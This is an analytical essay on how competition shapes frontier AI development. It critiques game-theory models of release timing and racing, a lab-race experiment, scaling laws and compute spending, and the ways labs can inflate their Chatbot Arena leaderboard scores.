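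Bueno de Mesquita suggests that the model may explain why some AI executives call for regulation of a technology they are investing billions of dollars in. A rule that slows everyone would free each firm from the pressure to keep up. This is plausible, but executives might also want rules because the rules would burden smaller rivals, or might think the technology is dangerous only in other companies' hands. Their public statements would fit any of these motives.

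The argument for racing at a loss only works if the harm is equally bad for a firm whether or not it takes part. Human extinction meets that condition, but most harms from a hurried release do not, because a lab that ships a faulty model usually suffers more from lawsuits and lost customers than its rivals do. The argument therefore doesn't explain well why a lab would cut two weeks of testing for false answers.

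### A game about release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies two firms whose models improve the longer they work on them. In Qi's example, the quality of a model after time t is 1 − e^(−t), where e is about 2.718, so quality rises quickly and then levels off towards 1. Money loses value at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Suppose the firm that releases first gets 60% of the market and the other gets 40%, and they get half each if they release together. A firm's payoff is its model's quality times its market share, discounted for the wait.

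A lone firm waits as long as quality is growing by more than 10% per unit of time. It releases at t = ln 11, or about 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91, and earns 0.715 from the whole market. If one unit of time is a year, the firm works on its model for about 29 months.

Two firms cannot both wait that long unless something binds them:

| Release dates | Earlier firm's payoff | Later firm's payoff |
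|---|---|---|
| Both at 2.40 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| One just before 2.40, the other at 2.40 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| One at 0.72, the other at 2.40 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Both at 0.72 | 0.238 | 0.238 |

If both plan to release at 2.40, either can gain by going slightly earlier and taking 60% of the market. Its rival then has a reason to go earlier still. The dates keep moving forward until leading pays no more than letting the other firm lead and releasing a better model later. The later firm has nobody left to beat, so it waits until 2.40 and earns 40% of 0.715, or 0.286. The earliest date worth leading at is therefore the solution of

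0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.286

which is t = 0.72, or a little under nine months. Quality is then only 0.51.

The paper concludes that both firms release at this date, but the equation does not imply that. If both did, each would earn 0.238, and either could earn 0.286 by waiting. The condition is consistent with one firm releasing at 0.72 and the other at 2.40. Qi cites four labs' model launches between 12 and 24 November 2025 as striking confirmation that rivals release together. But the corrected equilibrium has a long gap between launches, so the November launches are evidence against the game.

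Even a small first-mover advantage makes firms release much earlier. The first firm releases at time 1.05 if it gets 55% of the market, and at 0.38 if it gets 70%. If a third firm joins while the leader keeps 60% and the other two share the rest, Qi's formula gives a release time of 0.28.

These results depend heavily on how the firms divide the market. The leader gets its full 60% share by releasing a moment before its rival, and keeps that share even after the rival releases a model almost twice as good. On OpenRouter, by contrast, customers take weeks to adopt a new version and soon leave it for better ones, so a firm in that market would gain much less by releasing a poor model early.

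Qi also assumes that a better model is a safer one. That is reasonable for some faults, such as false answers, which further work can reduce, but much less so for misuse, since a more capable model may be more useful to a criminal. If so, releasing a weak model early could do less harm than releasing a strong one later.

In Qi's game, a mandatory waiting period between finishing and releasing a model delays the release without changing the model's quality. The waiting period discounts the payoffs from leading and from following by the same factor, so they are still equal at 0.72 and firms finish when they would have anyway. The equations therefore do not support Qi's claim that firms would hurry to finish earlier and produce worse models.

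### A prize for one lab and a danger for all

A lab may race because it wants to beat its rivals, or because some of the danger it creates falls on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models both reasons and tries to separate them.

The model covers a "takeoff" period, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The danger of losing control rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. Slower development therefore gives the labs time to learn, but they also spend longer with each dangerous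 model.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If they avoid one, each lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up from month to month. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. When every lab spends half its compute on capability research, delaying all of them by a month would reduce the total by about 0.083. Three labs under a common rule would accept that delay, because they would lose only a month's interest on the payoff, or 0.25%.

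A single lab that arrives a month sooner gains the same 0.25%, plus 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Slowing down would protect its rivals' value as much as its own, but the lab counts only its own third of that benefit. It will therefore accept a month of delay only if the delay removes at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points of risk.

The table shows the result of removing each reason for speed. The 37-month figure comes from putting the 3.1% research share into Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff.

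| What each lab takes into account | Hazard a month of delay must remove (points) | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: the prize, and a third of the hazard | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all of the hazard its own research adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A third of the hazard, with no reward for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
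| A common rule for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69 months are a result of the model, but the 18 months are an assumption. Gan took the length of the fast takeoff and its 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then adjusted how much the prize depends on speed until the labs in the model chose that share. Because this makes the contest account for whatever the model's other forces leave unexplained, it doesn't test whether real labs are racing for a prize.

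The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on which of the two forces he removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the chance drops to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it causes is three times as responsive to any reward for speed, including the prize, as a lab that counts all of it.

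Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest explains 69% of the gap if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%. So on average, the contest is the larger cause in the high-risk case and the smaller one in the low-risk case.

#### What one lab can do alone

If one lab adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06% and the others remain free to choose, the others reduce their shares only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound every lab. The rivals slow down because they have one fewer close competitor for the prize. If the prize were smaller, they could respond to one lab's modest restraint by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution, so the models differ on how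 far one lab's example would spread.

Labs also offset part of the benefit of better safety research by moving faster. If each month of safety research taught them 25% more, the chance of catastrophe at the old speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise their research share to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

In the main version of the model, adding labs makes the race faster. When there are two labs, they spend 11% of their compute on capability research. With three labs the share is 50%, and with four it is 95%, the most they can spend. This version assumes that each new lab brings its own compute and that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same. If each new lab instead adds as much hazard as an existing one, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises for up to five labs.

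Complete openness would remove both reasons to race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own contribution. The labs in Gan's model would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, which would give each lab back some of its advantage.

#### Where the calibration breaks down

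For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on a 50% research share. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into less time, so each month with a capable model is more dangerous, and hurrying through the period avoids more of that danger. If Gan keeps the original strength of contest, labs still race at the maximum in a 9- or 12-month takeoff.

The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month of delay reduces the risk so little that labs would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a prize for speed, so the contest explains none of the danger. This limit matters because surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff occurs, but this does not establish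 how much higher.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, regardless of the money it earns from customers along the way. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on that money, which gives them reason both to use compute for serving customers and to improve their models for those customers now. Gan's model therefore cannot show how much of their present speed comes from competing for future leadership. Its more reliable result is that labs acting separately move faster than they would under a rule that bound them all.

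### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited participants online and paired them, each playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did.

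The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize. The winner then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

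The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. People did not play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The structure of the game may explain the first of these results. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, they tie and each earns 59 units. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and faces only a ninth of the maximum risk. Their expected payoff rises to about 103 units when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 units when it is 90%, so a single unsafe move is very attractive in both groups, and almost equally so.

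The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. In the clearest one, players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of playing Unsafe next if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant after adjusting for players' first moves (p = 0.048) and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with a larger lead associated with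 slightly more unsafe play.

Players who were behind also had a reason other than fear to take risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study in which language models played the same game, explains that a company that ends behind never faces the setback. A player who expected to lose could therefore take the extra 1.4 units a round at almost no risk. A real lab that cuts its testing to catch up can still face a scandal or a lawsuit if it fails to take the lead.

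Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after seeing the data, and they warn against treating them as causes, since each choice depends on the whole history of a race. The participants were members of the public spending a few minutes on a game, with no engineers to consult and no third parties to harm. They all had a rival, so measuring how much competition itself adds to risk-taking would require a comparison group of participants who developed the same technology without one.

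## How competition favoured larger models and more computing power

Real labs gain much of their speed by buying computing power, whereas the players in these games choose their speed directly. Labs buy computing power because, since 2020, they have been able to predict how much a model will improve if they spend more on it.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of its training text. Researchers usually measure performance as loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. At one in seven, its loss would be 1.95.

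The best-known law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this equation to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, since nobody can predict a writer's next word with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. These terms shrink as N and D grow, but each doubling reduces them by less than the one before.

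Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed computing budget, a lab that doubles the size of its model must therefore halve the amount of text it trains on.

Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had reported similar regularities from work at OpenAI. Each tenfold increase in efficiently allocated compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a lab could train a series of cheap models and extrapolate to estimate the loss of a far more expensive one before paying for it.

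Scaling laws are very useful to a company that has to raise money before it trains a model. A new idea about how models should work may fail, and its inventor can seldom tell investors how likely that is. With a scaling law, the lab can roughly estimate how far another hundred million dollars of training will reduce a model's loss (its prediction error). Rivals can make the same estimate, so a lab that relies on scale alone can lead only by buying more compute than they do. Scaling laws also don't predict revenue, and in 2020 investors had to trust that customers would pay for the improvement.

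Four of the ten people who wrote the OpenAI paper later co-founded Anthropic. In its prospectus, the company still describes its models as dependent on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

### From larger models to longer training

Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to use most of any extra compute to make their models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers took much the same approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Jurassic-1 from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs had 178 billion, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model of 530 billion parameters on slightly less text.

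These models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and his co-authors found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks.

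The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its training runs. A training program makes large adjustments to a model at first and smaller ones towards the planned end, so a model halfway through its run performs worse than one whose run was planned to stop at that point. Using one schedule therefore distorted the team's estimate of how much a given amount of text improves a model.

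Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's training runs from a published graph and found that the constants in Hoffmann's equation fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the published constants were also rounded. They implied that a lab should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. With the corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658), the best ratio is about 20.

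*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice, but researchers are still improving the equation. On one collection of runs, a revised law in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the Chinchilla equation's error when extrapolating to larger models, though it did little better on the most distant predictions.

### Why serving costs favour smaller models

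As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, 20 training tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A lab also pays every time somebody uses the model. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model half the size costs about half as much to serve.

Suppose a lab wants to match Chinchilla's quality with a model half its size, at 35 billion parameters. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's size penalty is 0.0815 and its text penalty is 0.0752, so its loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Halving the parameters raises the size penalty to 0.1037, so the lab has to cut the text penalty to 0.0530 to reach the same loss. Solving 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0530 for D, the number of training tokens, gives about 3.65 trillion.

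| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Total penalty | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 0.1824 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 0.1567 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Half-size model | 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 0.1037 | 0.0530 | 0.1567 | 7.7 × 10²³ |

The half-size model takes 30% more compute to train, an extra 1.78 × 10²³ operations. But it uses 70 billion fewer operations for every token served, which offsets the extra training compute after about 2.54 trillion tokens. If the lab serves 10 trillion tokens in all, the half-size model needs 26% less compute over its lifetime.

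Whether a developer reaches the break-even point of 2.54 trillion tokens depends on how many customers it has. At a billion tokens a day, getting there would take seven years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was processing six billion tokens a minute, a rate that would reach 2.54 trillion in about seven hours. The saving is therefore largest for developers that already have the most users.

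The calculation is sensitive to the constants. With Hoffmann's faulty ones, the smaller model would need only about 2.6 trillion tokens and would take less computing power to train as well as to run. The equation is also less reliable for models trained on a great deal of text for their size. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 small models to see whether they would stop improving. None did, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, but they learned more slowly than equations fitted to shorter runs predict. The half-size model in the example, at 104 tokens per parameter, might therefore need slightly more than 3.65 trillion tokens.

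Developers have gone much further than this. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. Others, such as the K2 Team, reduce the cost of serving by activating only part of the model for each token.

Price competition gives labs another reason to make these savings, but ordinary cost-cutting probably explains more of the move to longer training. If two labs sell equally good models and the price falls close to the cost of serving, the lab with the 70-billion-parameter model has to lose money or charge about twice as much as its rival. But even a monopolist, which could pass the cost on to its customers, would rather pay less for compute. Meta gave the Llama weights away, so it didn't need to match rivals' prices, yet Sardana and colleagues note that it too chose small models for their low running costs. Price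 cuts also explained almost none of the share that frontier versions lost on OpenRouter.

### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and labs train it to do so mainly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. If it writes 5,700 tokens of working before a 300-token answer, the answer costs about twenty times as much to produce as it would without the working. Labs therefore use more of their compute while customers are using the model, and customers can pay for it as they go. This makes small models even more attractive, because the cost of each extra token is proportional to the model's size.

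In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that activates 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and published the weights. Through its API, DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh as much per output token for R1 as OpenAI charged for o1. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value, as investors feared that labs would need far fewer chips.

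V3 was cheap by the standards of the largest labs, but training it still took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times as many as GPT-3, by the 6 × N × D rule, counting only the active parameters. The $5.6 million for the final training run was also only part of V3's cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute spending at three other developers. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent $25 million to $58 million on compute to develop V3.

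The news that a strong model could be trained for much less money did not lead OpenAI or Alphabet to plan for less compute. Within days, OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive, said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before". Alphabet announced in February that it planned to spend about $75 billion on capital goods that year, and it ended up spending more.

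Rising demand is one explanation for the increase in spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Rivalry between labs could produce the same result. If an efficient method lets every lab train a better model on its existing chips, a lab that cuts its spending falls behind those that don't. The spending figures fit both explanations equally well.

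### A flagship with less training compute

Competition does not always make models larger. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that new post-training methods for reasoning let a lab cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

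OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it was in too much of a hurry. The methods needed many experiments, which take longer on large models, and Anthropic's models were already doing better at coding. On this account, competition from Anthropic led OpenAI to build a smaller flagship than it would have built with more time.

The timing fits that explanation, since OpenAI had months to change its plans. But Epoch AI was reasoning from outside the company and cites no internal record of the decision. It also acknowledges that OpenAI may have wanted a model cheaper to run, although OpenAI could have got one by training a small model to imitate a large one.

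Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. It cited an estimate that labs could expand this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of the compute used in pretraining would use as much as pretraining in eight months. After that, a lab could improve its models further only by increasing its total compute budget.

### What developers do with their compute

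The final training run gives a model its name, but it takes a small part of a lab's compute. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that published their research costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
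| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, on generating training text and on models the developers never released. These shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate how efficiently each company used its chips and what it paid for them.

Serving customers also takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly between research and serving its products in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Google DeepMind had nearly as much capacity as OpenAI, and Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

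A lab with more compute than its rivals can test more ideas and serve more people, even if its models are no larger. It may not keep the benefit of its experiments for long, because competitors can read its publications, hear rumours, or train their own models on its model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best models with published weights were four months behind the best closed ones.

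If imitation saved followers much of the cost of experimenting, they should spend a larger share of their research budget on final runs. MiniMax appears to fit this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Excluding its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, so the figures are inconclusive.

Investors have not consistently rewarded the lab with the most compute. Late in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that some companies "pull the risk dial too far" in their spending. In April 2026, Axios linked a fall in demand for OpenAI's shares to the company's heavy spending, which it contrasted with Anthropic's discipline. OpenAI treated its spending as a strength, and the newsletter writer taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that it was promoting its lead in compute over Anthropic.

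Anthropic was soon spending heavily too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. It also finds that Anthropic's spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. But customers' demand for Claude was also growing very fast, so Anthropic would have needed more chips even if it had no rivals.

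### Did rivalry lock the field into scale?

Some critics hold that labs keep relying on scale because their rivals do, and neglect approaches that might have worked better. The best evidence for this is that between 2020 and 2022, several labs trained models of very different sizes on about 300 billion tokens each, which turned out to be far too few. They probably copied one another, since labs working independently are more likely to converge on a good method than on the same mistake.

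But developers can also copy each other without commercial pressure. BigScience, a collaboration of mostly volunteer researchers, trained its model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022. It chose 176 billion parameters and about 366 billion training tokens, very close to GPT-3's proportions. BigScience had no customers to lose, but it wanted an open model comparable to GPT-3, and following a published design was the safest way to get one.

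Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned against building ever larger language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They asked how big was too big, and argued that pursuing size and benchmark scores drew effort away from other research. They wanted developers to consider the environmental impact and financial cost first, and to curate and document their training text instead of collecting it indiscriminately from the web. Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Timnit Gebru left the company in the dispute; she said she was fired, and Google said she resigned. The episode suggests that Google was protective of its work on language models, but competition may not have been the reason, since a monopolist might have been just as protective.

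Large labs also have a reason to avoid unfamiliar methods, because a full-size training run that fails can waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that labs with less compute may be more willing to gamble on ideas that save it, and gives two of DeepSeek's inventions as examples. One compresses the model's working memory of a conversation. The other simplifies reinforcement learning by scoring several attempts at a task against each other. But Epoch AI points out that labs with more compute can test more ideas and check whether they still work on a large model.

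Labs have changed their methods repeatedly since 2022, so they do not seem locked into pursuing size for its own sake. They gave up Kaplan's proportions of model size to training data after Hoffmann's team showed that they were wrong, and many then abandoned Hoffmann's because of the cost of serving models. They also adopted models that activate only some of their parameters, generated or selected better training text, and shifted compute to reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly outperform rivals' best models.

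Spending more compute has also continued to produce better models. In August 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. In 6% of them, mathematicians credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Sceptics in 2021 had good reason to doubt that predicting text would lead to AI that could contribute to mathematical research. These models combine large-scale pretraining with reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so their success doesn't show how much each part contributed. It also doesn't show what another approach would have achieved with the same money, because no other approach has received hundreds of billions of dollars.

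In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that for any list of models that a computer could generate, there is some set of correct answers on which every model on the list makes at least one mistake. The proof applies equally to small models and to programs of a completely different design, so it gives a lab no reason to choose them over a large language model.

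The timing also favours a technical explanation for the original choice. Kaplan and colleagues published their results almost three years before ChatGPT started the race for consumers. OpenAI was already under some commercial pressure, because it had a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft and hoped to sell its models, but it did not yet have a close rival to catch.

Rivalry probably has more influence on how much compute labs buy and how soon. The K2 Team, which is based at a university, uses largely the same methods as the companies. By the 6 × N × D rule, its flagship took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, which would cost between $2.5 million and $12 million at the prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. A university could not have spent that much, so the gap reflects funding as well as rivalry.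 But if most spending on new versions only makes up for rivals' progress, as Zhang and colleagues estimate, much of the companies' spending is an effort to keep up.

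## How public rankings and user approval steer training

A lab that spends money to keep up with its rivals needs to know whether it has succeeded. Customers and investors want to know too, and many of them look at leaderboards, public rankings of models by test scores or users' votes.

Labs also use such scores while they develop a model, as the K2 Team did in choosing its training data. Near the end of development, a lab usually has several candidates that differ slightly in their post-training, each better at different tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the best-known ranking, points out that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which candidate becomes the official model. The score then goes into the launch announcement. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that by April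 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by that ranking.

### Fixed tests and users' votes

In a fixed test, every model answers the same questions and a program checks the answers against a key. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. But a lab can train on the questions, deliberately or because copies have spread across the web, and many tests reward a guess over an honest "I don't know". Small marking decisions also affect scores. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 on the Artificial Analysis index after Artificial Analysis began accepting "The best answer is A" as a reply to multiple-choice questions, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

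The best-known ranking based on user votes is Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use for sports. Each model has a strength, π, and the probability that model A beats model B is

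P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

On the usual scale, a model ten times as strong as another scores 400 points more. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, its strength is 60/40, or 1.5 times B's, which is a lead of 70 points. If B wins 75 of 100 votes against model C, it is three times as strong as C and leads by 191 points. A should therefore be 4.5 times as strong as C and beat it 82% of the time, even if no visitor has compared them. Leads near the top are often much smaller, and a model 20 points ahead wins only about 53% of votes.

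Inferring results in this way works only if voters keep asking similar questions. Singh and colleagues found that the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters. A model that Arena mostly stopped showing early on keeps a score based on questions that voters now ask less often.

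### The best of many private tests

Arena lets labs test unreleased models under codenames. Singh and colleagues asked these unnamed models who had made them. From the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025, the month before it released Llama 4, ten to Google between January and March, and none to academic labs. A lab could see how each variant scored and release only the highest-scoring one.

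This raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a lab enters several identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. After 1,000 votes against equal opponents, a copy's win rate is typically off by 1.6 percentage points through chance. Near 50%, each percentage point equals about seven points on the scale, so the copy's score is typically off by 11. Some copies score too high and some too low, and the lab publishes the highest score. The table shows how far that score exceeds 1,200 on average, assuming normally distributed errors.

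| Identical copies tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

In its reply to the audit, Arena gave a similar estimate of about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It correctly added that the excess shrinks as new votes come in. If a copy gains 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes, about two points remain after another 9,000. But a lab announces its score at launch, before most of those votes are cast.

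Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, to Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the difference is only noise because the error margins overlap. That is true, but a lab that can choose which score to publish can still use the noise to get a higher rank.

The audit's larger estimates are less reliable. One passage puts the gain from private testing at about 100 points for ten variants, while another puts it at about 50 points for 20 variants. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena replied that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary.

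Real candidates differ, however, and two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena argues that helping a lab find its best-liked version is good, since real gains in score require a better model. This defence is fair if voters like the qualities users need. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disagrees, arguing that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users asking typical questions.

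### Unequal access to voters' questions

Labs whose models appear in more votes also collect more of the voters' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published weights received 29.7% between them. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of votes, while the highest figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%.

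Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may submit as many variants as it has capacity to test. It also said the audit put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. These figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The audit's final figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding models for which only the weights are published brings the total to 38.6%.

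To find out how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, and MMLU is a general test of knowledge. The model's win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled while its MMLU score fell slightly, so it had learned to answer the kind of questions Arena's visitors ask without becoming more knowledgeable.

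The improvement in win rate would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, many times what a lab could gain by testing 27 identical copies of a model and picking the highest scorer. But a language model judged the answers, and Arena rightly objects that nobody showed that human voters would agree. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's. That match held across existing models, though, and may not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of question.

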